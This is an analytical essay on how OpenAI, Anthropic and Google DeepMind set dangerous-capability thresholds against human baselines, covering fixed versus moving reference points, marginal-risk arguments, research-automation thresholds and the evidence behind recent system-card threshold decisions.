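The leading AI companies have published policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Most thresholds in these policies describe people the model would help or replace. Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on who those people are, what tools they already have and which year is used for the comparison.

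### Whom the companies compare with

Under OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the company won't deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model with "Critical" capability needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI (2026) published a second document in May to show how it meets new laws in California and the EU, but kept the first as the foundation of its approach.

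That second document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, still uses tools from 2021 as its baseline. For biological and chemical weapons, it considers how much a model helps a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model reaches the second of three tiers if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, relative to unlimited use of the tools available in 2021. Those tools include search engines, textbooks and scientific software but not ChatGPT, which came out in late 2022. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, so the 2021 reference date may change.

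The first tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over public information or search engines, but it doesn't specify a date for that comparison. Search engines now include AI summaries, so a model could add little to today's search and still help a novice far more than the tools of 2021 did. That model would fall into both tiers.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* has one threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. Anthropic doesn't specify what tools these people would otherwise have. A model crosses the threshold for novel weapons if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities could use it to do work that would otherwise require one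 of a few hundred world-leading specialists. A footnote explains that "otherwise" could mean, for example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, so the team in the comparison still has AI, but an older version.

OpenAI's second tier for cyberattacks covers models that give small organisations substantial uplift by removing "existing bottlenecks", again without specifying a date for "existing". Its third tier needs no human comparison, because it depends on whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used a similar description when it rated Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. The third tier's reference point can still shift, because defenders also use AI to harden their systems. Anthropic's policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

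AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for automated AI research. A model reaches it if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to the researchers' "2024 baseline". Anthropic's threshold requires either that its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or that AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because AI is automating the research.

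The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* used dates for some thresholds but not others. It compared the speed of AI progress with that of 2020 to 2024, but did not specify a date or a set of tools as the baseline for judging how much a model might help a low-resourced actor cause mass casualties. The company has since revised the framework.

| Threshold | People compared | Tools they have | Date |
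|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, known biological or chemical threats | Novices with a basic technical background | Any tools of the time | 2021 |
| OpenAI, cyberattacks (second tier) | Small organisations | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI, AI self-improvement (High) | OpenAI's researchers | Not stated | 2024 |
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background | Not stated | Not stated |
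| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-funded team without a leading specialist | AI models of the time, for example | 2023 |
| Anthropic, replacing researchers | Its entire research staff | Not stated | Not stated |

Thresholds that compare models with skilled people are the least clear about whether those people use AI. OpenAI's researchers had AI coding tools in 2024, but the threshold doesn't specify whether the hypothetical assistant engineer it describes would use them too. OpenAI's tiers for loss of control refer to "an expert human" and "the most expert humans" without mentioning their tools. Anthropic's researchers use Claude, but its policy doesn't specify whether a model has to match what they achieve with Claude or without it.

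### Fixed dates and moving references

A fixed reference, such as the tools of 2021, measures the total change since then, while a moving reference measures what a new release adds to what people already have. In an invented example, 5% of novices succeed at a dangerous task before any AI model is available, and a company then releases three models. Its policy requires new safeguards if a model at least doubles the success rate.

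| | Success rate | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 5% | | |
| First model | 8% | 1.6 times | 1.6 times |
| Second model | 12% | 1.5 times | 2.4 times |
| Third model | 18% | 1.5 times | 3.6 times |

A fixed reference requires the company to add safeguards at the second model, but with a moving reference it never has to, even though the success rate more than triples. A practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed called this a "boiling frog" problem, after the story of a frog that stays in water as it slowly heats up.

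A moving reference also makes the result depend on how often a company releases models. If the company had skipped the first model, the second would have raised success from 5% to 12% and crossed the threshold. Frequent small releases can therefore avoid safeguards that one large release would trigger, even if nobody intends this.

Small steps are also harder to detect. A trial with 80% power at the usual 0.05 significance level would need about 1,060 people per group to detect the rise from 5% to 8%, but only about 90 to detect the rise from 5% to 18%. A company that runs a comparison with 90 people per group at each release could find no significant difference three times in a row.

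Fixed references go out of date and are hard to recreate in a trial, partly because people have since learned skills that they would keep if the AI disappeared. A fixed threshold also stops distinguishing between models once they all exceed it. OpenAI treats all three of its GPT-5.6 models as High for both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. That rating is a good reason to keep safeguards on each model, but it doesn't show which one would add most to the danger if the safeguards failed.

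A company needs a fixed reference point to decide whether its models require safeguards at all, and a moving one to decide whether a particular release increases the risk. One trial can provide both if it has two control groups, one with the older tools and one with the best AI already available to the public.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for comparing with existing technology. It argues that policymakers should judge openly released models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add beyond that of existing technology such as search engines and closed models. An analyst would start with a specific threat, examine the existing risk and defences, and then look for evidence that the model makes the threat worse. Kapoor and colleagues found that research at the time was insufficient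 for this analysis in many areas of misuse.

Their argument is strong when attackers already have a good substitute. If a freely downloadable model raises novices' success to 18%, withholding an equally capable one protects nobody and deprives other users of its benefits. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* applies a related test by tracking only risks that are "net new".

One reply is that marginal risks can be small even when the total is large. Suppose that three companies each offer an equally capable model without safeguards, and that novices succeed 18% of the time with access to any of the three and 5% of the time without access. Withdrawing one model would leave the success rate at 18%, so each company can truthfully report a marginal risk of zero, even though the three together have raised the rate by 13 percentage points. Only a rule that covers all three companies would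 lower the rate.

This problem partly explains a change in Anthropic's policy. Earlier versions committed the company to keeping the absolute risk from its models acceptable, whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026, the policy has separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, because the company fears that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections will set the pace of development. If the absolute risk from the industry's AI is high and Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must publish an analysis of its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public and encourage regulation. If the marginal risk argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the decision.

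These conditions make the reasoning easier to check but don't remove the circularity. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis by reference to risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". A competitor's release is unavoidable for Anthropic, but not for a government that could regulate both companies. If the competitor says the same of Anthropic's models, each company uses the other to justify continuing. The argument also holds only if attackers can use the competing model. A capable model with strong safeguards is a much worse substitute for them than one anyone can download.

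### Replacing an expert who uses AI

Automation thresholds raise a different problem, because the AI that might replace workers also makes them more productive. Suppose a researcher completes 10 useful experiments a month without AI and 25 with it, while the AI alone completes 12. The AI outperforms the unaided researcher by 20%, but a company that replaced its AI-assisted researcher with the AI alone would lose 52% of the output.

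The company could run two copies of the AI to complete 24 experiments, or many more copies if it had enough computing power. That would work if the copies found different results and nothing depended on the researcher. If the researcher chose which problems were worth studying, extra copies might only produce more experiments of less value. Testing whether the AI can replace the researcher therefore means comparing whole teams on the same budget over a long project.

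However, comparing AI with AI-assisted experts can set a safety threshold too high. Suppose better models raise the AI-assisted researcher's output to 60 experiments and the AI's own output to 40. Replacing the researcher with the AI would still reduce output, but research now runs six times as fast as it did without AI. A company whose only threshold was full replacement would not cross it until people had almost nothing left to add.

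Anthropic's second condition covers this case by measuring the pace of progress instead of comparing AI with people. It requires as much progress in one year as two years would otherwise bring. The reference for this comparison includes the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI. If computing power and better algorithms together normally give a ninefold improvement in a year, doubling the rate means an 81-fold improvement in a year.

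Anthropic points out that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to double the rate of progress. If the rate grows with the square root of research labour and computing power stays the same, doubling it would take four times the labour. If AI does a share s of the work in almost no time, people can do 1 / (1 − s) times as much, so AI would have to do 75% of the work to produce that fourfold increase.

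Beating experts on single tasks is also weak evidence that AI can do their whole job. Suppose a job has ten steps, each of which must be completed before the next. The AI succeeds at each step 90% of the time and the expert 80%, but the AI notices and repairs only 30% of its failures, while the expert repairs 90%. After repairs, the AI completes 93% of steps and the expert 98%, so the AI finishes the whole job 48% of the time and the expert 82%. The AI would beat the expert on any single step scored on first attempts, but would still be the worse choice for the job. TasteVal's test of experimental design likewise left out part of a researcher's job, choosing the research problem.

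Anthropic has changed its human reference point as it has become harder to judge whether models have reached it. In March 2025, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling it out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than the company would like. The current threshold refers instead to replacing the entire research staff. This is easier to rule out, but a model could now automate all entry-level research without meeting that condition.

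The condition on the pace of progress applies if Anthropic either observes or expects a doubling, so the company can act on a forecast. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic announced on November 10, 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expects to build. A day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not meet it. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. The announcement is not evidence that Mythos 5.2 can replace a research team.

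### Threshold decisions in system cards

Companies explain their threshold decisions in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. In June 2026, Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research, and outside testing by METR supported this judgment. Anthropic later described Claude Opus 5 as comparable to Mythos 5 and "not close to substituting" for its researchers and engineers. For Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic relied on a comparison with Mythos 5, which scored higher on every automated evaluation.

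The reasoning about Sonnet 5 doesn't let small capability gains add up until a model crosses the threshold unnoticed, because if Mythos 5 is below the threshold, any weaker model must be too. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the original judgment about Mythos 5, and it assumes that the automated evaluations cover the abilities that matter for replacing researchers.

The decisions about novel weapons are less clear. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 did not cross the novel weapons threshold, but accepted that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Both can be true only because the threshold now requires a model to replace scarce specialists. A related threshold that Anthropic introduced in March 2025 covered models that could substantially uplift the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. It would have been much harder to conclude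 that Mythos 5 fell below that threshold.

In September 2026, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.1, again with some uncertainty. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that the model probably doesn't cross the threshold but finds the evidence thin. Anthropic relied mainly on experts who judged that the model lacked strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and a reliable sense of its own uncertainty, and inferred that a well-resourced team couldn't use the model in place of a leading specialist.

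One weakness is the small number of experts, possibly fewer than ten in all and only three for chemical weapons. Even if those three were a random sample and had all agreed that the model fell short, up to 63% of such experts could still disagree (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). With nine experts in agreement, the limit would be 28%.

The human baseline on one automated test of RNA sequence design may also have been too generous to people. They could spend two to three hours on the test, while the model had two hours of tool use, a GPU and a million tokens, which cost about $50 at the price the reviewers give. The reviewers estimate that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. Although the two sides had nearly equal time, the reviewers' pay figures of $150 to $250 an hour put the human time at $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times the price of the tokens.

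Unequal budgets for the model and the human participants matter more when a developer wants to rule out a capability. If a model beats people despite having fewer resources, the result is stronger evidence of capability, but if it loses, it might have won with more. OpenAI's governance framework treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It also describes cases in which OpenAI treated a model as over a threshold because the company couldn't rule out that it was. Under such a rule, weak evidence leads to more safeguards.

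The weakest step in the inference is from the model's own ability to a team's ability with the model. Anthropic's threshold concerns a team of well-trained scientists, who could supply some of the strategic judgment the model lacks and reject its bad ideas. A model clearly worse than a specialist could still be good enough for such a team. But the team might also fail to recognise the model's best advice, as assisted users often do.

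A direct test would give some teams the model and others a specialist, and set them all a harmless project of similar difficulty. If teams succeeded 60% of the time with a specialist and 30% with the model, detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 40 teams per condition. If each team had a different specialist, the trial would need a large part of a worldwide pool that Anthropic puts in the hundreds. A less demanding version could have a few specialists mark the teams' plans without knowing who had used the model, though it would test planning and not laboratory work. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers state which results would rule a capability in or out. For this trial, Anthropic would have to decide beforehand how close the model-assisted teams' results must come to those of the specialist-assisted teams for it to treat the model as a substitute.
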